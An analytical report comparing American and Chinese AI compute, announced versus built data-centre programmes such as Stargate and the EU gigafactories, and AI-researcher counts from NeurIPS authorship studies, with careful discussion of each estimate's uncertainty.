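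The Chinese supercomputer LineShine was still first on the TOP500 list in November, but TOP500 (2026) noted that China had reported no other big system. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counted 163 American systems and 18 Chinese ones, which put China seventh by number of systems. The same list therefore supports claims that China leads the world and that it trails six other countries, but neither ranking is much evidence about AI.

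### Chips in a country, chips it owns and chips it uses

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses a large cluster of chips in Johor, Malaysia, that it set up with the American company Oracle. These chips count toward Malaysia's total by location, China's by use and, if Oracle owns them, the United States' by ownership. Pilz and colleagues count chips by location. Epoch counts them by the company that controls them in its owners data, and by the company that runs its work on them in its users data.

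Counting chips by owner instead of by user makes a difference even within the United States, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.2 million, which is close to the total for all of China.

For China, the important gap is between what its companies own and what they can use. ChinaTalk estimated the total from four sources:

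| Source of Chinese compute | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Remote access is the largest source and the least certain. ChinaTalk's analyst combined reports about particular clusters in Southeast Asia and elsewhere with a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. The four large American cloud providers declined to say how much of their compute serves Chinese customers. A blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a possible range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents, with the lower end much more likely.

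ChinaTalk suggested that Chinese companies could not use this compute for large training runs because of the delay in sending data between China and a foreign data centre. A reader objected that this delay should not prevent training. The objection seems right, because the chips training a model must exchange data quickly with each other, but the engineers can be thousands of kilometres away. Chinese rules against exporting user data may be a bigger obstacle.

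As a check, Nick Corvino separately estimated for ChinaTalk how much compute China would need to train and run its models. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, and ChinaTalk later gave the combined result as 2.5 to 2.8 million. This agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are so uncertain that it could be partly luck. For example, Corvino assumed that Chinese businesses use AI models through paid connections at about 40% of the American level, and companies in both countries disclose little about this.

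### Official Chinese totals

Chinese officials and institutes publish figures that sound much larger than Western estimates. *The Dark Pool*, a China AI Dispatch newsletter, attributes a figure of 1,882 total exaflops to China's industry ministry and argues that differences in method can't explain so large a gap. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech on the National Data Administration's website that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025.

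These totals cannot be compared directly with H100-equivalents, because Chinese sources often don't state the arithmetic precision. If the ministry's figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, 1,882 exaflops equals about 1.9 million H100s, close to the Western estimates for chips inside China. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals about 950,000. Either way, there is no large hidden stock. The 16-bit match does not confirm the Western estimates, though, because the ministry may count older or smaller chips that Epoch excludes. Pilz and colleagues also found that Chinese sources sometimes report one total for several campuses, or give the number of server racks instead of chips.

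Official comparisons between countries are even less reliable. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government institute. The white paper gives China 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31%.

A rough check suggests the academy's 31% American share is too low. IDC put Chinese capacity at 725 exaflops at the end of 2024. If that was 39% of the world total, the American 31% would be about 576 exaflops, or fewer than 600,000 H100s. According to public reports collected by Pilz and colleagues, Meta had 350,000 H100s at that time and Microsoft at least 475,000. The academy may have used another year or definition, but its ranking would require leaving out most of the chips American companies are known to have bought.

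### Chinese chips and export controls

Export controls have made China's legal chip purchases easier to count and its illegal ones harder. When the United States restricted sales of its best AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China. After new rules banned these a year later, it sold the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its H200. Analysts can trace these models in Nvidia's accounts because almost all of them went to Chinese buyers. But the restrictions also gave buyers a reason to smuggle better chips, and new court cases can change the estimates of how many were smuggled. After prosecutors alleged that executives of the server company Supermicro had plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

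Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reports alone point to nearly 300,000. The median would be about a third of China's total compute, and Epoch added it to its ownership data on 30 April 2026. Epoch's earlier estimate that China had just over 5% of world compute excludes these chips.

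Chinese-made chips have become China's largest legal source of AI compute. American officials stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's main supplier, measured by rated speed. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C, together equivalent to 700,000 H100s.

Estimates of how fast this supply can grow differ widely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, at 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) a year. A 910C contains two dies, so even ten million would be enough for five million chips, equivalent to nearly 4 million H100s. That is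 over four times ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese chipmakers so far.

However, a die is of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Huawei could therefore make many more dies and still fall far behind in finished chips. SemiAnalysis' number is best read as an upper limit on one component.

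Rated speed also overstates what Chinese chips can do in training. China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued ("AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?"), but only up to a point, because chips that work together must exchange results and wait for each other. Huawei's own network for linking chips carries less than half as much data per second as Nvidia's and works less well with common AI software, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, though the gap is narrowing.

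### The American lead as a range

The ratios below use these estimates. In all but the first, the American figure is the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents held by the five largest American owners, which leaves out others such as xAI.

| Estimator and date | What the estimate compares | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Known clusters located in each country | 4.8 at 16 bits, 7.7 in H100-equivalents |
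| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips companies own, without smuggled chips | About 13 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips companies own, with smuggled chips | About 7 (range 5–9) |
| ChinaTalk, using Epoch's world total | Chips Chinese companies own or can use abroad | About 5 (range 3–8) |

An error in Epoch's estimates for Huawei or Nvidia would affect all of the last three rows, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch. The 13 to 1 ratio is the least useful for judging what China can do, because it leaves out chips that are almost certainly in China. For chips in Chinese hands, about 7 to 1 is a reasonable central estimate. Including rented compute lowers the ratio to about 5 to 1, partly because this counts some American-owned chips on both sides.

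The ratio also depends on what the compute is used for. If Huawei's chips delivered only half of their rated speed in training compared with Nvidia's, China's 2 million H100-equivalents would be worth about 1.65 million, and the American lead would grow from 7 to 1 to about 8.5 to 1. For running trained models, the correction shrinks the lead. The H20 has little arithmetic power but fast memory, and it matches an H100 on some of this work. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Counting each as a full H100 would raise China's total to about 3.3 million and cut the American lead to about 4 to 1.

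Exports of Nvidia's H200 could change the ratio faster than Chinese production could. In April 2026 Epoch reported that Nvidia was preparing to sell the chip to China, and ChinaTalk left the orders out of its total because regulators had not settled them. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so a million of them would add more than four times as much rated compute as all the H20s that China bought. China's total would rise from 2 million to 3 million H100-equivalents. If American companies bought nothing in the meantime, their lead would fall from 7 to 1 to less than 5 to 1. If they doubled their stock instead, it would grow to about 9 to 1.

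## Announced data centres and national computing programmes against what was built

Forecasts of the American lead in compute depend heavily on data centres that companies and governments have announced but not finished. Several of the largest plans are now old enough to compare with what was built. The table lists capacity in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts) of electrical power, or in chips or server racks where the sponsors report those instead.

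| Programme | Announced | Who was to pay | Contracted or appropriated | Spent | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, United States | $500 billion over four years (January 2025) | SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX | Over 10 GW "secured", by OpenAI's account | About $31 billion on the capacity now running | About 0.8 GW in Abilene, Texas (estimate) |
| EU gigafactories | €20 billion, within InvestAI's €200 billion (February 2025) | EU, member states, private investors | Up to €10 billion of public money on offer; no contracts | Nothing on construction | None |
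| UK public compute | Twentyfold expansion by 2030 (January 2025) | British government | Up to £2 billion planned to 2030 | About £225 million on the largest machine | About 5,400 chips in that machine |
| IndiaAI Mission | 104 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, over five years (March 2024) | Indian government, with private cloud companies supplying chips | 20 billion rupees budgeted for 2025–26 | About 1.7 billion rupees in the first year (revised estimate) | About 38,000 chips for rent |
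| Stargate UAE | 1 GW (May 2025) | The Emirati company G42 and partners | – | – | First 200 MW due in 2026 |
| China's national computing network | Eight regional hubs (February 2022) | Central and local government, companies | – | 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment by mid-2024 | 1.95 million server racks |

A dash means the sponsors have not published a comparable sum. The British, Indian and Chinese figures are official and date from 2024 and 2025, and capacity in all three countries has probably grown since.

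### Stargate after almost two years

In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project*, the partners said they would "immediately" begin deploying $100 billion of a planned $500 billion. By 1 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, all eight buildings of the first site were running and had cost about $31.2 billion. That is less than a third of the $100 billion and 6% of the planned total. The partners have certainly spent more, because Epoch's figure leaves out unfinished sites. It is less certain that all eight buildings were running. Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors in September that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW of computers. Epoch inferred that the last two were ready from how long the earlier ones had taken.

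Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (April 2026) lists seven American sites that would draw more than 9 GW in total, including power for cooling and other overheads. Abilene accounts for 1.2 GW of that, or about 13%, and nothing was running at the other six. If the other six cost as much per gigawatt as Abilene, all seven would cost about $235 billion, less than half of the $500 billion announced, although newer chips could raise the price.

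Epoch first estimated Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW, when four buildings looked finished from above, but halved the figure after Oracle said that only 200 MW of computers were operating. Six days later, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its 2029 goal of securing 10 GW, which included capacity under signed contracts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reported that OpenAI had contracted 3 GW in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon. In August, OpenAI leased another campus of 10 GW, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The lease roughly doubled the capacity OpenAI had secured, but did not increase the capacity it could run that month.

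### Public programmes

The European Commission first planned up to five gigafactories, its name for very large AI computing sites. It now wants at least seven, with up to €10 billion of EU and national money and a hoped-for €20 billion from private investors, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). An informal call drew 77 proposals for 60 sites, the European Commission says, but the formal competition opened only on 30 July 2026. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but one part of the competition now closes on 3 December and the other on 4 February 2027, according to the *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the competition. EuroHPC JU set the February date to give member states time to finish their budget procedures.

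Adding up national pledges would overstate the European total because, as EuroHPC JU explains, a government's pledge lapses if no site in its country wins. The public side will pay by buying computing time, so the winners will have to raise much of the construction money themselves. CDE Almería (2026), a European documentation centre in Spain, put the awards in early 2027 and the first construction work in 2027, but it wrote this before the deadline moved.

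Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 0.5% as many H100-equivalents as Epoch estimates for Abilene. It serves university researchers, so the gap reflects the scale of American companies more than any failure in Bristol. India's government mostly subsidises the rent on chips that private cloud companies own. The 38,000 figure therefore covers chips that start-ups and researchers can book, some of which would probably have been in Indian data centres anyway.

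The first phase of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi is 200 MW of a planned 1 GW, as the forecasting company FutureSearch notes. Press reports often gave the 5 GW capacity of the surrounding campus instead, which will have other tenants.

China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" network is the oldest of the six and the most fully built. The government chose eight hubs to move computing work from crowded eastern cities to places with cheap power. China's National Data Administration said in 2024 that 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment in the hubs had drawn in more than 200 billion yuan. The larger sum is weaker evidence because it may include spending that companies would have made without the programme. Neither sum is specific to AI, since the racks can hold ordinary servers.

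### How a headline grows

Sponsors usually announce a total for several years, and commentators then compare it with another sponsor's annual budget. Stargate's $500 billion over four years averages $125 billion a year. India's five-year total averages about 21 billion rupees a year, but the government budgeted 5.5 billion for the first year and then cut that to 1.7 billion.

Private pledges can also make up most of a public programme. When European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced €200 billion for InvestAI, €150 billion of it was money that companies and investors had pledged to invest in European AI. The other €50 billion was the EU's contribution, which included money it hoped to raise from others.

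Some of the money pays for projects that already existed. Workers began clearing land at Abilene in May 2024, almost eight months before the White House event. The site's developer, Crusoe, applied to build a 360 MW power plant there five months before the event, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. LeMagIT's *IA américaine : Stargate abandonne son premier datacenter* ("American AI: Stargate abandons its first data centre") adds that Oracle had already planned to occupy the first two buildings. LeMagIT was wrong that OpenAI was abandoning Abilene, but the construction dates fit its claim about Oracle. The first 200 MW would probably have existed without Stargate. Isambard-AI also predates the British plan of 2025.

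Announced totals can include options as well as firm orders. In September 2025 OpenAI announced sites that could deliver over 5.5 GW, including a "potential expansion" of 600 MW near Abilene. The partners gave up the expansion in March 2026. *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that they had never finalised the lease, so no firm order was cancelled. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe on a 900 MW site next door, and construction of a 450 MW building for it began in October. The United States therefore kept the capacity that OpenAI's programme lost, which is what matters for a claim about countries.

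Inflation in announced totals is easiest to miss when the same project is announced twice. In 2023 the British government promised a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Its successor shelved the £800 million plan in August 2024, then announced £750 million for an Edinburgh supercomputer in June 2025. Adding the two announcements gives £1.55 billion for one machine. Delays can also cause double counting. The consultancy NF Group told the Russian newspaper Vedomosti that developers in the Moscow region had announced 199 MW of data centre capacity for 2026, of which about 66 MW will open. They have announced more than 160 MW for 2027, but about 80% of that is capacity postponed from 2026. The announcements for the two years add up to about 360 MW, or about 230 MW if the postponed capacity is counted only once.

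The same capacity can also be counted twice across companies. Amazon's 2 GW for OpenAI counts toward OpenAI's secured capacity, and whatever Amazon pays to build it is part of Amazon's capital spending.

### Power, permits, chips and finance

In Texas, requests for electricity have run far ahead of construction. In April 2026 ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, was assessing requests from large customers for more than 410 GW, over 87% of it for data centres. The state's record demand is about 85 GW. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, reports these figures and classes 311 GW as "phantom" demand. That would leave about 46 GW of the data centre requests, or one in eight, which would still raise peak demand in Texas by more than half.

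Developers inflate the queue because applying is cheap and nobody knows which site will get power first. Latitude Media (2026), an energy news site, reports that they often pursue several sites at once. A developer who wants one 500 MW data centre and applies in four places adds 2,000 MW to the queues. If one application succeeds and the developer drops the other three, the records show a 75% cancellation rate, even though the developer has built everything it wanted. Texas now requires applicants to prove that they control the site and to pay a study fee of at least $100,000, and speculative requests have begun to slow.

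Real projects also wait for power. Cleanview reports that connection times in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as many as seven. Manufacturers quoted waits of up to seven years for the most efficient gas turbines, so Crusoe bought turbines based on jet engines for Abilene instead. On-site gas plants also need permits. Texas stopped approving them for two months in autumn 2026, then allowed a 2.6 GW plant for OpenAI's Shackelford County site, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026). An earlier permit had covered less than half of the power the site needs.

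The developers of Stargate's New Mexico site proposed two gas-fired plants, each with emissions just under the limit at which stricter rules apply, and the state regulator doubted that they could stay below it. Oracle withdrew the turbines in April 2026 and chose fuel cells, which also need gas. The pipeline that would supply the gas has not been built. A state office refused to let it cross public land, and in May federal officials began a full review of the route. Oracle still told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects full capacity in late 2028.

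A delayed data centre can become less attractive when newer chips come out. Nvidia's next generation would have been on sale by the time power reached the proposed Abilene expansion, so OpenAI would have been paying for outdated hardware. Tom's Hardware also cites failed financing talks there and reports that Oracle was carrying more than $100 billion of debt for its Stargate commitments. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that Microsoft and G42 delayed a $1 billion data centre in Kenya after talks with the government over payment guarantees broke down.

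Local opposition has become a larger obstacle in the United States. Developers cancelled at least $260 billion of projects in 2026 after sustained opposition, about half of it between July and September. These figures come from the energy news site Heatmap and were reported in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). About half of the projects that met resistance in 2026 were cancelled, but this rate does not cover projects that met none. The $260 billion total is uncertain because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost.

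### How many projects arrive on time

Of 110 large data centre projects worldwide that were due in 2025, 26% were late, according to the research company Sightline Climate. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) adds that another 10% had quietly changed their dates. If the two groups do not overlap, 64% kept to their original schedule. Sightline counted only nine cancellations, so delays were much more common.

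Sightline expected 30 to 50% of the projects due in 2026 to be late. In February developers planned at least 16 GW for the year, but up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so most of that capacity was unlikely to open by December. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that SynMax, which analyses satellite images, found about 40% of American sites at risk of delay, though the companies deny it.

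Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the popular version of these findings, that half of American capacity planned for 2026 was delayed or cancelled. They argue that Sightline's list consists largely of publicly announced megaprojects by inexperienced developers, which no careful forecaster would have expected in 2026. One company, for example, promised 300 MW of a 5 GW "Data City" in 2026, but satellite images show no progress. SemiAnalysis' forecast of how much capacity the largest cloud companies will build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months.

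SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, and the fact that it has barely changed doesn't prove it right. The two positions are still compatible, because projects in press releases often slip, while those with land, power and equipment slip much less. Even serious builders can be too optimistic. The developer of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius aimed to finish its first 50 MW in four months but took ten or eleven. By the end of 2025, it had about 25 MW running of the 100 MW it had promised.

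Completion rates based on recent announcements understate how many projects will eventually be built. MEED cites a database from the research company GlobalData in which 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025, or 90%, had not reached construction. That share would be normal even if every project went ahead. GlobeSt (2026), a property news site, reports that the large sites Epoch tracks took between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Nobody can calculate a final completion rate for projects announced in 2025 before about 2029.

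Construction starts show what is being built before it opens. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses satellite images to date each American data centre from when its foundations and steel appear. In November 58 GW was under construction, against 65 GW operating. Developers started 11.7 GW between April and June, 8.4 GW in the next three months and 4.6 GW in October alone. Cleanview covers data centres of every kind, so its totals are much larger than those for AI sites, but they show that a building boom is under way in the United States, even though many announced projects have not materialised.

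### Idle capacity in China

A finished data centre may also be underused. China's National Data Administration reported that about 63% of the racks in the eight hubs were in use in mid-2024. This figure counts racks with equipment installed, so it would include racks whose servers were switched on but idle.

Estimates of actual use are lower and rougher. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, according to two Chinese news outlets, up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle. This is an upper figure relayed from the press, so it is weak evidence for a national average. The explanation was plausible, though. Local governments and inexperienced investors had rushed to build after ChatGPT appeared, often far from customers and with chips linked in ways that suited training. Meanwhile, demand was moving toward running trained models, which needs quick responses.

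Chinese companies were renting large amounts of compute abroad while machines in China reportedly sat idle. This could happen if the idle machines are slow, badly connected or in the wrong place, in which case China's installed total overstates what its best laboratories can use. These reports predate the growth in AI use over the past eighteen months, which may have filled some of the empty sites. American data centres are not fully busy either. Idle time and maintenance keep average power use at the large AI sites Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, at 60 to 80% of capacity, according to its estimates.

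### Company capital spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta report their spending on buildings and equipment every quarter, and auditors check the annual accounts. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, more than three times the annual average announced for Stargate. Early that year they had planned to spend about $320 billion, so they exceeded their plans by more than a quarter. After their first-quarter results for 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). By October, Heatmap expected the largest technology companies to spend more than $800 billion, though that group may include others such as Oracle.

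These forecasts have been too low because they cover only about a year, and the companies have already ordered much of the equipment. Investors can also sue managers who mislead them. A company that spends more than it forecast may have paid higher prices for chips and memory without building more. The totals include spending outside AI and outside the United States, but they are a much firmer basis for comparing countries than the announcements.

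### How far to discount an announcement

Six programmes are too few and too different to give a single percentage by which to discount every announcement, but the delay studies do support a rule based on the stage a project has reached. Estimates of capacity over the next eighteen months should include only projects that are running or have buildings under construction, and should assume that between a quarter and a third of projects will be late, as in 2025. Everything else should be treated as declared spending, whatever opening date the sponsor gives. Large companies' capital spending forecasts for the current year need no such discount, at least while the boom lasts.

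Abilene allows a rough check of the rule. In January 2025 work had begun on two buildings and was probably starting on two more, which would have given a forecast of about 410 MW of computers by mid-2026, close to Epoch's estimate of 412 MW for July 2026. But four more buildings were running by November, when the forecast would have been too low by half. Abilene is also a single site, and the one that Stargate's partners could start first. Beyond eighteen months, the rate at which developers start new buildings is a better guide than the announcements.

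## Where AI researchers train, work and move

Researchers can move between countries, so a claim about AI talent may concern either a stock (the number of researchers in a country at a given date) or a flow (the number who arrive or leave over a period). "China has more top researchers than the United States" is about stocks, while "researchers are leaving America for China" is about flows. Commentators often treat evidence about one as proof of the other.

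The two are linked by simple accounting:

researchers now = researchers before + newly trained + arrivals − departures − people who left the field

The number of AI researchers in a country can grow while many emigrate, as long as its universities train enough new ones. The country's share of the world's researchers can also fall when nobody leaves, if other countries train people faster.

### Tracing authors' careers

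No country keeps a register of AI researchers, so most studies take the papers from a selective conference, usually the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), and look up where each author earned a first degree, went to graduate school and works now. MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago, started the best-known series, the Global AI Talent Tracker, using papers from the 2019 conference.

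MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 186 of the roughly 2,700 papers at NeurIPS 2022. The team searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources for information on the papers' 867 authors. Because NeurIPS had accepted about a quarter of submissions, MacroPolo treated its authors as roughly the top 20% of researchers. The team put the margin of error at 7 percentage points, which matches the usual formula for a share near one half, 0.98/√n, if n is the number of papers. Using the number of authors would give a smaller margin, but co-authors often work in the same place, so each one adds little new information.

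MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compares the tracker's first two editions, for 2019 and 2022. The share of authors with a first degree from China rose from 29% to 47%, while the share working outside their country of origin fell from 55% to 42%. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) reports that the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42% between the same two years, while the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. Much of China's rise therefore came before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

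### China's share in 2025

After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China continued its series with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), which covers the 2025 conference. They used AI tools to look up far more people than MacroPolo had, and they also used a larger group of authors for 2022. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the main shares to one decimal place, and Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* gives the head counts behind them.

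| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All authors | 9,617 | 25,677 |
| Authors traced | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| Working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-trained authors working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Implied number in the United States | about 4,460 | about 8,780 |
| Implied number in China | about 2,610 | about 10,420 |

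The last two rows apply the shares to all authors, which assumes that the untraced authors work in the same places as those Ma and Yang could trace.

A country's share of researchers can fall while its number of researchers rises. If a pool of researchers doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and the US share falls from 46.4% to 34.2%, the number in the United States still rises from 464 to 684. The NeurIPS pool more than doubled, so the number of authors working in the United States roughly doubled, while the number in China quadrupled. The US share could have fallen this much without any researcher leaving the country.

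Some of the growth reflects changes in the conference. NeurIPS accepted 2.2 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, and the number of distinct authors per paper rose from 3.6 to 4.4. A laboratory that starts listing ten authors on a paper instead of five can double its author count without hiring anyone. The doubling and quadrupling are therefore more useful for comparing the two countries than for measuring how much talent either has gained.

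Roughly half of the rise in China's share came from a larger proportion of authors training in China, and the other half from a larger proportion of those authors working there. In 2022, 46% of authors had trained in China and 57% of those worked there, or 26% of all authors. In 2025, 57% had trained in China and 69% of those worked there, or about 40% of all authors. If the proportion who stayed had remained at 57%, the 2025 share would have been about 33%.

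American employers still attract Chinese-trained researchers. Ma and Yang found that these researchers' share of authors working in the United States rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. More graduates could also stay in China over this period because the number of graduates grew so fast. According to the news site KrASIA, 38% of top researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. If that share was the same in the larger sample, the number of Chinese-trained authors in the United States rose from about 1,700 to about 3,700, while the proportion of all Chinese-trained authors who worked there fell from about 38% to 25%.

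Ma and Yang also report that the United States had a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures match the number of traced authors who work in each country minus the number who took a first degree there (about 3,500 minus 1,369 for the United States). Some of these people moved decades ago, so the figures don't measure migration in 2025 alone. As a share of all traced authors, the American surplus shrank from 27% in 2022 to 21% in 2025.

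### How firm the lead is

MacroPolo's original 2022 sample put 42% of authors in the United States and 28% in China, while the larger sample gives 46.4% and 27.1%. The difference is within MacroPolo's margin of error, but it affects the size of the American decline. By 2025, the American share had fallen 8 points using the original sample and 12 using the larger one. China's share rose about 13 points with either sample, so its gain is the firmer result.

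The Economist repeated MacroPolo's method on a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. Half of them had begun their careers in China, and nearly 70% of the researchers with Chinese first degrees had stayed, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The share who stayed agrees with Ma and Yang's 69%. The share who began in China is 7 points below their 57%, a larger gap than chance should produce, since the margin for a sample of this size is about 4 points.

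The gap may come from how each team found its authors. Ma and Yang relied on people who keep structured online profiles of their education and jobs, Hindustan Times notes, and Chinese-trained authors may be more likely to have them. The Economist may also have treated authors with no traceable degree differently. If its figure is right and the other proportions in Ma and Yang's data hold, China and the United States each had about 36% of authors in 2025. There is therefore strong evidence that China has caught up by this measure, but the evidence for a lead depends on how one study found people.

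Conference authorship is also an incomplete measure of talent because it leaves out company staff who never publish. Companies produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index. Ma and Yang accept that their sample contains too many academics. They think this could change the direction of the trend for Europe but not for the United States or China. It could still affect the size of the gap, since the data understate the American share if American laboratories publish less than Chinese ones. Google ranked first among institutions in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, but a company can fall in such a ranking by submitting fewer papers, even if it loses no staff.

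A first degree is a rough stand-in for nationality. A Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan counts as American, and MacroPolo counted Hong Kong as part of China. MacroPolo's 2019 data also placed doctoral students in the country where they were studying. A student halfway through a doctorate in Beijing would count as having stayed in China, even if she takes a job in California two years later.

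Researchers who are refused a visa to the host country still appear in the sample, because NeurIPS does not require authors to attend for their papers to be accepted. However, the risk of refusal could discourage some people from submitting.

China could now lead among NeurIPS authors overall while the United States still leads among the very best of them, who may matter more for breakthroughs. For 2022, MacroPolo traced all 955 people who wrote the 190 papers that the organisers chose for oral presentation, about the top 2% of the field. Far more of them worked in the United States than in any other country.

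### Counting everyone

Wider counts of AI researchers disagree about whether the United States or China has more. Stanford HAI writes that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, with 220,520 AI authors and inventors in 2025. The data come from Zeki, a company that looks for people outside China. They therefore support an American lead over India and Germany, the next two countries on the list, but not over China.

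City AM cites the research data company Digital Science for the opposite claim, that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Zhang (2025), writing for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, describes a report that put China's AI research workforce at 52,000 in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015. This total and Zeki's count different kinds of people, so comparing them, which would give the United States a four-to-one lead, is not like for like. Zeki counts anyone who has left a trace such as a paper, a data collection or a model, while the Chinese figure comes from a study of high-quality publications.

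### Whether researchers are leaving the United States

The best evidence on departures comes from following the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and were studying or working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere, a loss of a little over 2% a year. Because the sample is small, the true proportion who had left by 2025 could plausibly be between about 8% and 21%.

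Many had reasons to leave the United States. From 2018, American officials restricted student visas and considered banning Chinese students altogether, and prosecutors brought cases against Chinese researchers. Many of those cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt the US government had racially profiled them. Sheehan, who had also worked on MacroPolo's original study, called America's record of keeping these researchers "honestly quite surprising", according to KrASIA.

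The study counted people by where their institution is headquartered, so a researcher at an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count as remaining at an American institution. Somewhat fewer than 87 may therefore live in the United States. The group also includes only people who had reached America by 2019, which leaves out, for example, a student who graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2024 and never applied to go abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang argue that the United States has kept the Chinese researchers it had but seems to be attracting a smaller share of new ones.

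A small number of departures can still matter. Of the ten who went to Chinese institutions, two founded companies, two took leading AI jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download, and American start-ups build products on them.

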